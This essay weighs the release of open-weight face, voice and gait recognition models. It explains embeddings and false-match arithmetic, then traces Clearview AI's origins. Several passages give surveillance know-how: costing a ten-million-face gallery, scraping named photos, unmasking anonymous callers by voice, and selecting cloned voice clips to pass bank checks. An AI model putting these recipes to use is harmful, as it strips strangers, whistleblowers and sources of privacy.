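# Should developers release open-weight face, voice and gait recognition models?

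## What recognition models do and what releasing their weights means

A recognition model is a neural network used to tell people apart by face, voice or gait (the way they walk). Phone makers use these models to unlock a phone for its owner, airports use them to match travellers to their passport photographs, and police use them to identify suspects. A model's weights are the millions of numbers it acquired in training. If its developers publish them as open weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developers' involvement. Developers can also keep the weights private, open access in stages, or limit access to approved applicants.

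The main misuse is identifying a stranger from a photograph or recording without their consent. This is an entrenching harm because each instance takes only a little privacy from one person, but the harm grows and becomes hard to reverse as databases, institutions and habits form around it. A chain of shops that has enrolled every visitor, trained its guards to act on the alerts and shared its list with the police will not easily give up the practice.

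An early case is *OpenFace*, a free face recognition package from Carnegie Mellon University that reached version 0.1.0 on 13 October 2015. Brandon Amos, who built it with colleagues at the university, published the code and trained weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them for any purpose. In the README, the introduction to the code, he wrote that the group was using the software to help cognitively impaired users understand the world around them, and that it did not support "applications that violate privacy and security". The following year, the paper *OpenFace* (Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan, 2016), written for readers without expertise, gave a broader aim of narrowing the accuracy gap between public systems and the private systems of large companies. This aim conflicts with the disclaimer, because making face recognition easier to use helps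 stalkers as much as carers.

### From photograph to decision

Most face recognition systems work through the same steps as OpenFace. Software first detects the face in an image and crops the picture around it. It then shifts and rotates the crop so that the eyes and nose fall in about the same place every time. A neural network called the encoder turns the aligned picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lies close to other embeddings of the same person and far from those of other people. A short calculation compares two embeddings and gives a similarity score. The system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold that its operator set beforehand. Voice and gait systems start with a sound recording or a video of someone walking instead of a photograph, and the steps from the encoder onwards are the same.

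Each step discards information. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) traces the reduction in a typical modern system from a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values to a face crop of 12,544 pixels, then to an embedding of 512 numbers, then to one score. Da Hora argues that the harm begins with this reduction, before any error or misuse, because institutions come to treat the embedding as the person, and concludes that they should abandon the technique. Anyone who accepts that argument would also oppose releasing the models. For others, the embedding's small size matters because a person with modest storage can keep millions of them.

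The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings a and b of n numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Many encoders, including OpenFace's, scale every embedding to length 1. The denominator is then 1, and the score equals 1 − d/2, where d is the squared distance between the two embeddings.

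Amos's README compares two photographs of John Lennon and one of Eric Clapton. The squared distance between the Lennon photographs was 0.310, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.85 (1 minus half the squared distance). Between one of them and the Clapton photograph, the squared distance was 1.241, a similarity of about 0.38. Amos noted that a distance threshold of 0.5, equivalent to a similarity of 0.75, separates the two men, so the system accepts the Lennon pair and rejects the mixed one. On a larger set of photographs, the best threshold averaged 0.71, a similarity of about 0.65. The right threshold depends on the faces and the photographs, and the person who runs the software chooses it.

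### How an encoder learns to recognise strangers

One common way to train an encoder is to have it identify people in a large set of labelled images. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. Their network had a final layer with one reference direction per person, and training pushed each image's embedding towards the right person's direction. They made the task harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the two, so an image scored well only if its embedding fell well inside that person's region. After training, they discarded the final layer, and with it the list of 85,000 people, leaving a 250-megabyte network that turns any face into 512 numbers. The method is still in use, and *LFD* (2026), a study of face recognition with lensless cameras, describes the same steps.

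OpenFace uses another method, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, developed at Google. Training proceeds by triplets: an anchor image, a second image of the same person (the positive) and an image of someone else (the negative). With f(x) for the embedding of image x, the training adjusts the weights until

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

where α is a margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, two pictures of one person must lie closer together than pictures of two different people, with some room to spare.

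A network trained by either method can recognise people who were not in its training data. To satisfy the training objective across thousands of faces, it has to pick up the features of a face that stay constant when lighting, pose and expression change, and that skill carries over to new faces. Schroff's team tested on about a million images of people who did not appear in training. Deng's team removed from the training data everyone who appeared in the tests, then hid photographs of 530 people among a million images of others. Their encoder ranked the right person first in 98.35% of searches after they had corrected many wrong labels in the benchmark by hand, and in 81% on the original labels. Amos described the OpenFace embedding as "a generic representation for anybody's face". A recipient can therefore enrol a neighbour or a protester the developer has never heard of. The Next Web's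 *Watch this open-source program recognize faces in real time* (2015) reported the developers' estimate that ten reference photographs of a person were enough.

### Verification, identification and their errors

Verification is a one-to-one check of whether two samples come from the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification is a one-to-many search. The operator submits a new image, recording or walking sequence, called the probe, to search a gallery of stored embeddings, which are often linked to names or web pages. The system ranks the gallery by similarity to the probe and returns the best candidates. Both tasks run on the same encoder, so one published for unlocking phones can also be used to search crowds.

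Two error rates describe a verification system at a given threshold:

false match rate = accepted pairs of different people / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = rejected pairs of the same person / all pairs of the same person

The false match rate and the false non-match rate both depend on the threshold, according to the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) from NIST, the US standards institute, which tests face recognition algorithms. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. On one demanding benchmark, Deng and colleagues' encoder rejected 4.4% of same-person pairs at a threshold where it wrongly accepted one different-person pair in 10,000. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that the accuracy of most of them varied widely across demographic groups.

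A false match rate of one in 10,000 is low for unlocking a phone, but in a search it applies to every entry in the gallery. A probe compared with a million strangers at that threshold will produce about a hundred false matches on average. NIST (2021) therefore treats the error rates of one-to-many search as depending on both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. It also distinguishes identification, where the threshold is above zero and weak candidates are dropped, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and the system returns its top candidates however weak they are.

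The person in the probe may not be in the gallery. OpenFace came with a demonstration program that identifies ten film and television actors. When Amos gave it two photographs of John Lennon, who is not one of the ten, it returned the actor David Boreanaz both times, once with a confidence of 0.28 and once with 0.56. A careful user would reject the first match, and perhaps the second too, but the software can't make users do so.

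### Four things a developer can publish

When developers say they are releasing a model, they may mean the paper, the training code, the weights or a gallery, and each gives recipients something different.

A paper gives outsiders the method for building a recognition model, but not the trained model. Google's FaceNet, trained on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people, reached 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test in which a system decides whether two news photographs show the same person and guessing scores about 50%. Amos and colleagues rebuilt the system from the FaceNet paper, using about 500,000 public images of some 10,000 people. When they announced version 0.2.0 of their system, OpenFace, in 2016, they reported 92.9% accuracy, up from 76.1% for their first model, and blamed the remaining gap on lack of data. The paper alone did not let them match Google's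 accuracy, but Google's advantage did not last. By 2018, Deng and colleagues had reached 99.83% on the same test with a far smaller training set than Google's.

Training code saves the recipient from having to write a program from a paper, but training still requires labelled images and computing time. Amos's first model took about 300 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and improvements in version 0.2.0 cut that to about a day. The code is most useful to an organisation that already holds a large collection of labelled faces, such as a social network or a government with a passport database. Deng and colleagues released their cleaned training images along with the code, which removes the main obstacle for everyone else.

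Releasing a recognition model's weights gives recipients a trained model that they can run without training data or much equipment. According to OpenFace's *Models and Accuracies*, the default model takes about 59 milliseconds to process a face on an ordinary eight-core processor. The weights contain no names, so a recipient who wants to identify people must still find photographs of them. Public web pages contain many such photographs, and Clearview AI, an American company, built its gallery by collecting billions of face images from online sources.

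A gallery supplies the identities, and together with its encoder it forms a working identification system. Different encoders place the same face at different points, so a gallery made with one is hard to search directly with another, and OpenFace's developers warned users that embeddings from their own successive models were not compatible. A simple conversion can sometimes overcome this. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) took embeddings from one encoder and searched for them in a gallery made with another. On a set of 500 celebrities, the right person came first in 0.57% of searches. When they computed a single rotation from the embeddings of 350 of those people and applied it to the remaining 150, the figure rose to 98.5%. An attacker would need embeddings of the same photographs from both encoders to compute the rotation, and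 the largest of these tests covered only about 3,200 people. Even so, a developer should not count on a leaked gallery being unreadable because its encoder stayed private. The closest thing to a gallery in OpenFace's own release was the ten-actor demonstration.

### Why a developer cannot recall or monitor the weights

A developer that offers recognition as an online service keeps the weights on its own machines. Users send images and receive results, so the developer can log requests, refuse searches for strangers, close an account or correct a fault for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these powers, because recipients can run the model on their own computers, even offline, without the developer knowing whose faces they compare.

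Developers cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. By April 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms counted 3,602 forks of the OpenFace repository, which are copies that users of the code-hosting site GitHub made under their own accounts. The forks contain the code but not the weights, which Carnegie Mellon University hosted on its own servers and could have stopped offering at any time. Doing so would not have affected the files that people had already saved, or the version that the software company Wolfram distributes as *OpenFace Face Recognition Net*, a file of only 15 megabytes. Nobody knows how many private copies exist, and they keep working even after a better or safer version is released.

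A written request does not restrict how people use a released model. In his sentence about privacy, Amos stated what the developers supported, but the Apache licence did not make it a condition of use. Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan repeated the sentence on the *OpenFace* website under the heading "Please use responsibly!" Further down the page, their list of notable projects included a home-surveillance dashboard that uses OpenFace to recognise faces. A householder's camera may be harmless, but the developers could not check whose faces it stored. The README that Ecosyste.ms recorded in 2025 no longer contains the privacy sentence.

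## What a released face, voice or gait model lets someone do

An encoder cannot identify a stranger without a gallery of embeddings to search and a link from the matching entry to a name, such as a social media profile, a staff list or a police record. Suppose someone photographs a woman on a train. The encoder converts the photo into an embedding, and a search of the gallery finds the closest match. That entry links to the web page her picture came from, which includes her name.

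A released model provides only the encoder, so the effect of the release depends on how hard it is to get samples to compare against and the names that go with them. Both are easy to find for faces, because people post photographs of themselves beside their names. Recordings of named voices are rarer, and labelled footage of people walking hardly exists outside research collections and camera networks.

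### A face search over ten million people

Encoders like the one from Deng and colleagues produce 512 numbers per face. At 4 bytes a number, an embedding takes 2,048 bytes, so ten million of them take about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Storing a 100-byte web address with each one, so that a face can be traced to a name, adds a gigabyte. The photographs take up a terabyte at 100 kilobytes each, but the person building the gallery can delete them once the encoder has processed them.

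Running the encoder on every photograph takes the most computing time. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) allowed developers' software at most 1.5 seconds on one processor core to find and encode the face in a still photograph. At that limit, ten million photographs would take 15 million core-seconds, or about 4,200 core-hours. A server with 64 cores would finish in under three days, and the job would cost about $210 at an illustrative rental price of five US cents per core-hour. A faster encoder would cost less. OpenFace, which takes 59 milliseconds a face on an eight-core machine, would encode the same photographs in about a week, but it is too inaccurate for a gallery of this size.

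Searching is even faster. Comparing one probe with ten million embeddings takes about five billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The American vendor ROC (2025) reported that its software searched 12 million records on modest hardware in 1.45 seconds in NIST's one-to-many test.

A few hundred dollars of computing therefore covers a gallery as large as the population of Portugal. Collecting the photographs and their names takes more work, but Clearview AI showed that a small company could do it. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) pooled four datasets that developers use to train face encoders and got about 69.6 million images of 3.1 million identities, or about 20.6 million images of 702,000 identities after removing duplicates and unusable pictures. These datasets heavily over-represent celebrities, so the woman on the train is probably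 not in them. Anyone who wants to find her has to gather photographs of people like her, from a town, a university or a social network.

### How many strangers a search returns

The expected number of false matches in a search is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false match rate:

expected false matches = N × f

If each stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of 10 million people will return ten strangers on average, whether or not it also returns the right person.

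*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) measured how many genuine matches a stricter threshold rejects on IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. The table below shows the share of same-person pairs accepted by its encoder, which was trained on 4.2 million public images. The last two columns apply the formula to a small gallery and a large one.

| False match rate | Same-person pairs accepted | Expected false matches among 500 people | Expected false matches among 10 million people |
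|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.3% | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.6% | 0.005 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.8% | 0.0005 | 10 |

The table's column for 500 people deserves as much attention as the one for ten million. Most discussion of face search concerns enormous databases, but a free encoder is most reliable on small groups, where the searcher often already knows the names. A man who wants to identify a woman he saw at a student party does not need a copy of the web if he has the profile pictures of her 500 classmates. At the loosest setting in the table, a public encoder searching those pictures will return the wrong person in only about one search in twenty.

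The formula assumes that the false match rate from the benchmark holds, on average, for the comparisons in the search. The average of ten does not require the comparisons to be independent of one another. Independence matters for a different quantity, the chance that a search returns no strangers at all. If the comparisons were independent, that chance would be

(1 − f)^N = 0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

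or about one search in 22,000. Real comparisons are not independent, because all of them use the same probe. A blurred or ordinary-looking face may resemble hundreds of entries and a distinctive one may resemble none, so the ten is an average over very uneven searches.

Accuracy also depends on who is in the gallery, because people of the same sex, age and ethnic group resemble one another more than random pairs do. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but barely changes searches for women. A false match rate averaged over all kinds of pairs will therefore understate the errors for someone whose group makes up much of the gallery.

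Benchmarks also have too few comparisons to measure very low false match rates. IJB-C has about 15.6 million different-person pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million corresponds to only about 16 false matches. An operator searching a database of ten million people would need a rate of about one in a billion to keep false alarms to one search in a hundred, and IJB-C is far too small to test for that.

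### When the person is not in the gallery

Ten false matches are a nuisance when the person in the probe is in the gallery, since the right entry will usually rank above them. If that person is absent, every result is wrong, and the best of them may look convincing. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic research assumes every probe has a match in the gallery. False arrests, however, happen because the person in the probe was never enrolled and the top-ranked person is someone else.

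A larger gallery makes this worse. Adding people leaves the scores of true matches largely unchanged but gives the search more chances to find a lookalike. Argueta and colleagues tested how this affects witnesses, using a pretrained encoder with the same design as the one Deng and colleagues released. They had 104 participants learn a suspect's face by sorting photographs, then look at six pictures one at a time and say whether each showed the suspect. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the suspect with the closest-scoring other person from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. They kept the other five pictures the same.

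Participants picked the lookalike in 8% of line-ups when it came from the 500-image gallery, 9% with the 5,000-image gallery and 20% with the largest. With the largest gallery, they correctly said that the suspect was absent only 37.5% of the time. They also felt surer of their wrong choices than with the 5,000-image gallery, though not measurably surer than with the 500-image one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used eight suspects, all Black men, and students from one university, and because the largest gallery came from a later release of the dataset than the others, but the direction of the effect fits the arithmetic. Police galleries are far larger than 24,000 images. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs, and the examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates.

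Shops face the same problem every day, because almost none of their visitors are on the list of suspects they search. If a chain has 10,000 people on its list and its system has a false match rate of one in a million, each innocent visitor has about a 1% chance of setting off an alert. A million visitors a year would then produce about 10,000 false alerts. Hom and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that the system at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, generated thousands of false matches. A private person with a downloaded encoder lacks the examiners and procedures that police departments use to catch some errors, so a stranger who looks like the target may be accused or visited instead.

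### Face accuracy, from police photographs to drones

NIST's one-to-many tests measure how well commercial systems find an enrolled person in a large gallery. The main figure is the miss rate, the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return them above the threshold. In an earlier round, the French company Idemia matched 99.88% correctly in the police-photograph category, with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By July 2024 the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a fixed false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in searches of police photographs against 12 million identities and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by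 more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement comes from the company itself and leads with the categories it won.

At these levels, some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test images. For its 2021 report, NIST removed pictures that did not belong in the police-photograph set, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. Every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result.

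Police and visa photographs show people facing the camera in good light. Hom and colleagues found that face recognition in video of people paying no attention to the camera improved greatly between 2015 and 2024. On a concourse, with a gallery of 48,000 people and a threshold that allowed ten false positives over 48 hours of footage, the lowest miss rate fell from 35% to 5%. In a public space, with a gallery of 4,800, it fell from 26% to 1%. The miss rate for news footage of celebrities was still 20%, because the cameras often filmed them from the side.

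Public encoders do much worse on poor images. Babnik and colleagues tested their encoder on SurvFace, a set of faces from surveillance cameras, without further training it on such images. At a false match rate of 1%, it accepted only 16% of same-person pairs. On drone video, with 58 people in the dataset, it ranked the right person first for 75% of frames when the drone was following its subjects and 44% when the drone was watching an area. Both figures beat those of earlier public encoders. The researchers aimed to improve recognition in low-quality images and acknowledged that this could strengthen surveillance. They listed the release of their code and trained models among their measures against misuse, on the grounds of transparency, but the release also lets anyone with a camera use the improved models.

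With a free encoder, an ordinary person already needs only photographs and names to build a usable search tool for clear portraits. Police forces and border agencies can buy better systems from vendors, so a free encoder most helps people whom vendors would refuse or who could not afford a contract, such as a stalker, a small private investigator or a shopkeeper with a camera.

### Voices on video and on the telephone

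The x-vector design, which replaced an older statistical method called the i-vector, turns voice recordings of different lengths into embeddings of a fixed length. It processes each recording in short overlapping slices, then computes the embedding from averages and measures of spread across all the slices. Its developers trained it to classify speakers, much as face encoders learn to classify faces. ECAPA-TDNN, a later and still common design, also learns how much weight to give each slice and each acoustic feature, so that silence and noise count for less.

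Developers compare these encoders on VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities, including interviews. Its first part has more than 100,000 recordings of 1,251 people. The second, which researchers use for training, has over a million recordings of 5,994 people. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that this rate fell from 8.8% for the i-vector to 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb's standard test.

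The best error rate is now much lower. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, adapted a speech model trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio in 143 languages to tell speakers apart. Its error rate was 0.12% on the standard VoxCeleb test and 0.55% on a harder version. They also cut the model's size by 80%, which raised the error rate by only 0.04 percentage points, and published the weights. A separate version trained and tested on the Chinese CN-Celeb collections had an error rate of 4.67%, which shows that VoxCeleb is a relatively easy test.

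Telephone speech is harder still. NIST's 2024 speaker evaluation used calls and video soundtracks in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English, with some test segments as short as five seconds. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) took a publicly available encoder with an error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb and trained it further on telephone recordings. Its error rate on the NIST evaluation was still 8.06%. Their own systems had error rates of about 6.5% to 14%. *Xi+* (2025) reports about 18% for an x-vector on the same evaluation and about 12% for a newer encoder. The telephone line isn't the only cause of the higher error rates, because the evaluation also changes the language and mixes calls with video.

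Barahona and colleagues also found a simple way to recover some of the loss. They trained an encoder on VoxBlink2, a set of YouTube recordings of 111,284 people, after degrading the audio to sound like telephone calls. They then fine-tuned it on real calls, and it beat every system trained only on NIST's recordings. Using longer training clips lowered the error rate to 6.47%. Someone who downloads a general speaker encoder and has a collection of recorded calls can do the same.

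Shortening a clip reduces accuracy less than a telephone line does. *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (Myoung, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared full recordings with shortened clips. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate rose from 1.03% on full recordings to 1.76% with two seconds of speech and 3.04% with one second. The error rate of the paper's own system rose from 0.78% to 2.29%. One second is about the length of a spoken name, so a clean fragment from a doorbell or voicemail recording may be enough to compare with a known voice.

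Even these low error rates are poor by the standards of face search. At the threshold that gives an equal error rate of 0.55%, a search through a gallery as large as VoxBlink2 would return about 600 strangers, and at 6.47% about 7,200. An operator would set a stricter threshold to reduce these false matches, but would then miss more of the right people. Voice identification research still uses small galleries. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) reports tests with 10 to 150 enrolled speakers. Across different groups of 75 people, the baseline system correctly detected and identified between 76% and 92% of speakers.

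Named voice galleries belong mainly to organisations that already record people, such as banks that let customers log in by voice, call centres that screen for known fraudsters, American prison telephone companies and intelligence agencies. Outsiders find it harder to collect named voices than named faces, because most people have never posted a recording under their own name, though podcasts and short videos are changing that. The easier misuse is therefore a small search by someone who already has a list of suspects. An employer with recordings of 50 staff and an anonymous call to a regulator needs only to find the closest voice among the 50. At a false match rate of 0.12%, the search would return a stranger about once in 17 attempts. At 6.47%, it would return about three strangers each time, which is still a short list. A free speaker encoder is therefore a threat to people who speak in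 confidence, such as whistleblowers and journalists' sources, even without a large gallery.

### How a speaker encoder helps to clone a voice

A speaker encoder can also help to imitate the person it recognises. One common voice-cloning system joins three networks. The speaker encoder turns a few seconds of the target's speech into an embedding. A synthesiser uses that embedding and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound. The synthesiser trains on transcribed speech from many people, along with their embeddings, so it learns how a voice varies as the embedding changes. Given a new person's embedding, it can then approximate that person's voice. Google researchers showed in 2018 that an encoder trained only to verify speakers could be used in such a system. Some image generators use face embeddings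 in a similar way to produce pictures of a particular person.

The encoder also lets an impersonator check how closely generated speech matches the real voice. He can generate a hundred versions of a sentence, encode them all and keep the closest match. If a bank's voice check uses the same encoder or a similar one, that clip is the most likely to pass.

A verification encoder is only one part of a voice-cloning tool. The synthesiser works with embeddings from the encoder used in its training, so replacing that encoder means retraining the synthesiser. Some newer systems work directly from a sample recording and have no separate speaker encoder. Releasing another encoder is therefore most useful to people building their own synthesiser. A developer who judges a speaker model only by how well it identifies people would miss its use in voice cloning.

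### Gait and the cameras it depends on

Gait recognition methods differ in what they extract from the video before passing it to the encoder. Silhouette methods keep only the walker's outline in each frame. Skeleton methods track the positions of the joints, which removes clothing and body shape but also discards useful information. Learned-feature methods, such as BigGait, use a large general-purpose vision model to find features in the colour video that stay the same for each person. Much of this work uses OpenGait, a free toolkit for training and testing gait models.

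Gait recognition looks almost solved in laboratory tests. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) reports that its method ranked the right person first in an average of 95.5% of searches on the CASIA-B dataset. The dataset contains 124 people, filmed from 11 angles as they walked normally, with a bag and in different clothes.

Outdoor and public-space collections are closer to what a camera operator would face. According to *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026), GREW has 26,345 people on 882 cameras, and Gait3D comes from 39 cameras in a supermarket. SUSTech1K, an outdoor set of 1,050 people, labels conditions such as changed clothing. *DPAGait* (2026) compares many encoders on these sets. GaitBase is OpenGait's baseline, DeepGaitV2 is a deeper successor, and the last row shows results for DeepGaitV2 when given silhouettes with the skeleton drawn inside. The figures are the share of searches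 in which the right person came first.

| Encoder | Input | GREW | Gait3D | SUSTech1K, normal walking | SUSTech1K, changed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitBase | Silhouette | 60.1% | 64.6% | 81.5% | 49.6% |
| DeepGaitV2 | Silhouette | 77.7% | 74.4% | 83.5% | 46.3% |
| SkeletonGait | Skeleton | 77.4% | 38.1% | 55.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepGaitV2 | Silhouette with skeleton | 79.2% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 51.8% |

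Combining several inputs raised the best results to about 86% on both GREW and Gait3D. A change of clothes still lowers accuracy, because a coat alters the outline that silhouette methods depend on. The highest figure for changed clothing on SUSTech1K is 64.8%, from *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026). The best encoder in the *DPAGait* comparison reached 88.6% on CCPG, a collection of 200 people focused on clothing changes, so the size of the loss depends on the collection. SkeletonGait loses more than half its accuracy when people in SUSTech1K change clothes, although skeleton methods should ignore clothing. Darkness lowers accuracy even more, cutting DeepGaitV2 from 83.5% to 27.3%. Obstacles such as a counter or a parked car have a similar effect. In one comparison in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a method designed for partly hidden walkers put the right person first in 26.2%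 of searches, about a third of the underlying network's rate for unobstructed walkers.

The results for unfamiliar cameras matter most for a release decision. The DPAGait encoder, which adds a three-dimensional body model to the silhouette and skeleton, ranked the right person first in 81.6% of searches on Gait3D when it was trained on other people from the same supermarket, and in 26.3% when it was trained on a different dataset, SUSTech1K. When it was trained on Gait3D and tested on SUSTech1K, the figure was 47.3%. The older encoders in the comparison did worse. Someone who downloads gait weights and uses them on footage from a new street should expect poor results.

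A shopping centre, transport authority or large employer that runs its own cameras can do better, because it films the same people repeatedly from fixed angles and can use the footage to train the encoder for its own site. Four consumer-grade graphics cards were enough to train DPAGait. The operator can also attach names. When a person taps an access card, pays at a till or shows their face to a camera, the operator can use that to label the footage of them walking before and after. Even without a name, the system can follow a visitor from camera to camera and recognise them the next week. Gait adds most to face recognition when the face is turned away, covered or too small to read.

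An operator that stores only silhouettes can still use them to recognise people if it runs a good encoder on them. A silhouette hides the face and skin, but the accuracy in these tests comes from the outline and movement that remain. Gait researchers still often describe silhouettes as private, and the DPAGait paper contrasts them with colour video on those grounds.

### Recognition at long range

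Gait is more useful in long-range surveillance, because a distant face covers too few pixels for a face encoder to work with. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) to recognise people from far away, and from drones and other raised cameras, by combining the face with gait and body shape. Researchers also use the programme's data to test gait encoders. *Mind the Gap* reports its BRIAR results partly as the share of searches in which the right person is among the first twenty, whereas it uses the first five for Gait3D and GREW. A list of twenty is better suited to an analyst who will check the candidates by other means than to an automatic alarm.

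NIST's video evaluation tested face recognition but not gait. Hom and colleagues used a gallery of 48,000 people, a long lens, cooperative subjects and a threshold that raised a false alarm in 1% of searches. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even when warm air blurred the picture, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The algorithms were commercial, and a public face encoder that struggles with an ordinary surveillance camera would do worse. Long lenses and drones are the expensive part of such a system, so a free long-range gait or face model would mainly benefit governments and contractors that already own the cameras, including governments without a research programme like BRIAR.

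### Who gains from each release

The table sets the accuracy of published research models beside the people who could put them to use.

| Type | Accuracy in published research | Who has a gallery | Who gains most from free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Accepts 91–97% of same-person pairs in mixed photographs and video frames, at false match rates from one in a million to one in 10,000; 16% on surveillance images at a rate of 1% | Police, border agencies and social networks; anyone who copies named photographs from the web | Individuals and small firms that no vendor would serve |
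| Voice | Equal error rate of 0.1–1% on celebrity video; about 6–18% on NIST's telephone and video test | Banks, call centres, prison telephone companies, intelligence agencies; anyone with recordings of a small group | People with a short list of suspects; builders of voice-cloning tools |
| Gait | Right person first in up to 86% of searches on GREW and Gait3D; in changed clothing, up to 65% on SUSTech1K and 89% on CCPG; 26–47% for one 2026 encoder trained on either SUSTech1K or Gait3D and tested on the other | Operators of camera networks | The same operators, once they have trained the model on their own footage |

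## Face search built from public parts: Clearview AI and others

Clearview AI, which sells face search to American police, began as the kind of small operation that gains most from free recognition software. Hoan Ton-That, the founder who built its app, had never worked on face recognition and started from published research and shared code. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, revealed the company's existence in January 2020 and told its history in a 2023 book, *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Most of what outsiders know about its origins comes from her reporting and her interviews about the book.

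### How Hoan Ton-That built Clearview

Ton-That grew up in Australia and taught himself to code at 14 from MIT's free online lectures. He left university at 19 and moved to San Francisco, where he made quizzes that more than six million Facebook users installed, according to PBS's *Kashmir Hill chronicles the rise of controversial AI app in new book*, which reprints the first chapter of Hill's book. He then made phone games and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. In 2016 he was working on facial recognition with Charles Johnson, who ran a right-wing news site. HuffPost reported that Johnson told an acquaintance the technology might "identify every illegal alien in the country". Ton-That, Johnson and Richard Schwartz founded SmartCheckr in 2017, and Clearview AI took over its assets the same year. The investor Peter Thiel put in the first $200,000.

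Clearview's encoder started from other people's work. Hill told The Verge that Ton-That learned about face recognition from academic papers that researchers shared online. She told RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that he relied on code and algorithms from sites like GitHub. He then recruited someone with more experience with neural networks, and the company tuned its encoder on faces from the internet. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI, Trust Stamp add biometrics research leaders amid patent pushes* names Terence Liu as the engineer who worked with Ton-That to improve the early prototype.

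Clearview later trained on 70 million online photographs, about as many as Wei and colleagues got by pooling four research datasets. Its engineers digitally added glasses, masks and other coverings to the training images so that the encoder would learn to recognise partly hidden faces. Training on scraped photographs also makes the people in them slightly easier to find. With more than a million other faces in the gallery, Deng and colleagues' ArcFace encoder ranked the right person first in 79.7% of searches for people in its training data and 75.7% of searches for other people.

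For the gallery, Ton-That needed photographs with identities attached. Venmo, an American payment app, showed live transactions on its home page, each with the user's picture and a link to their profile. Hill told EFF, a digital rights group, that Ton-That wrote a program that loaded the page every few seconds and saved the pictures and links, which gave him millions of faces. The profile links identified the people pictured, so nobody had to label the photographs. The company later copied photographs from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube and millions of other sites.

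As Clearview grew, it also tried to buy data. 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots* cites an investor document describing millions of dollars in spending on data. The company could start with free parts for its software, but a gallery of this size took money and years to collect.

### Which open-source code he used

It is unclear from Hill's public accounts which release Ton-That started from. In her interviews with EFF, Fresh Air (*Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*) and The Markup (*Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid in Public"*, 2023), she describes the borrowed software in general terms and names no library, paper or set of weights. When The Verge's interviewer called the system open source, she said it was not completely open source.

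OpenFace is an obvious candidate because Carnegie Mellon had published its code and weights by October 2015, in time for a prototype in 2016 or 2017, but nothing in these interviews connects Ton-That to it. The ArcFace encoder is another possibility for a later stage, since it appeared in 2018, when the company was still small.

Whether Clearview started from public weights or other public material matters to a developer deciding about weights, because only weights would have given the company a working demonstration before it had any training data. Either way, it soon had a large collection of faces and an engineer to train a model on them, so any public weights it used probably affected how quickly it started more than how accurate its system became.

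### The tools that Google and Facebook held back

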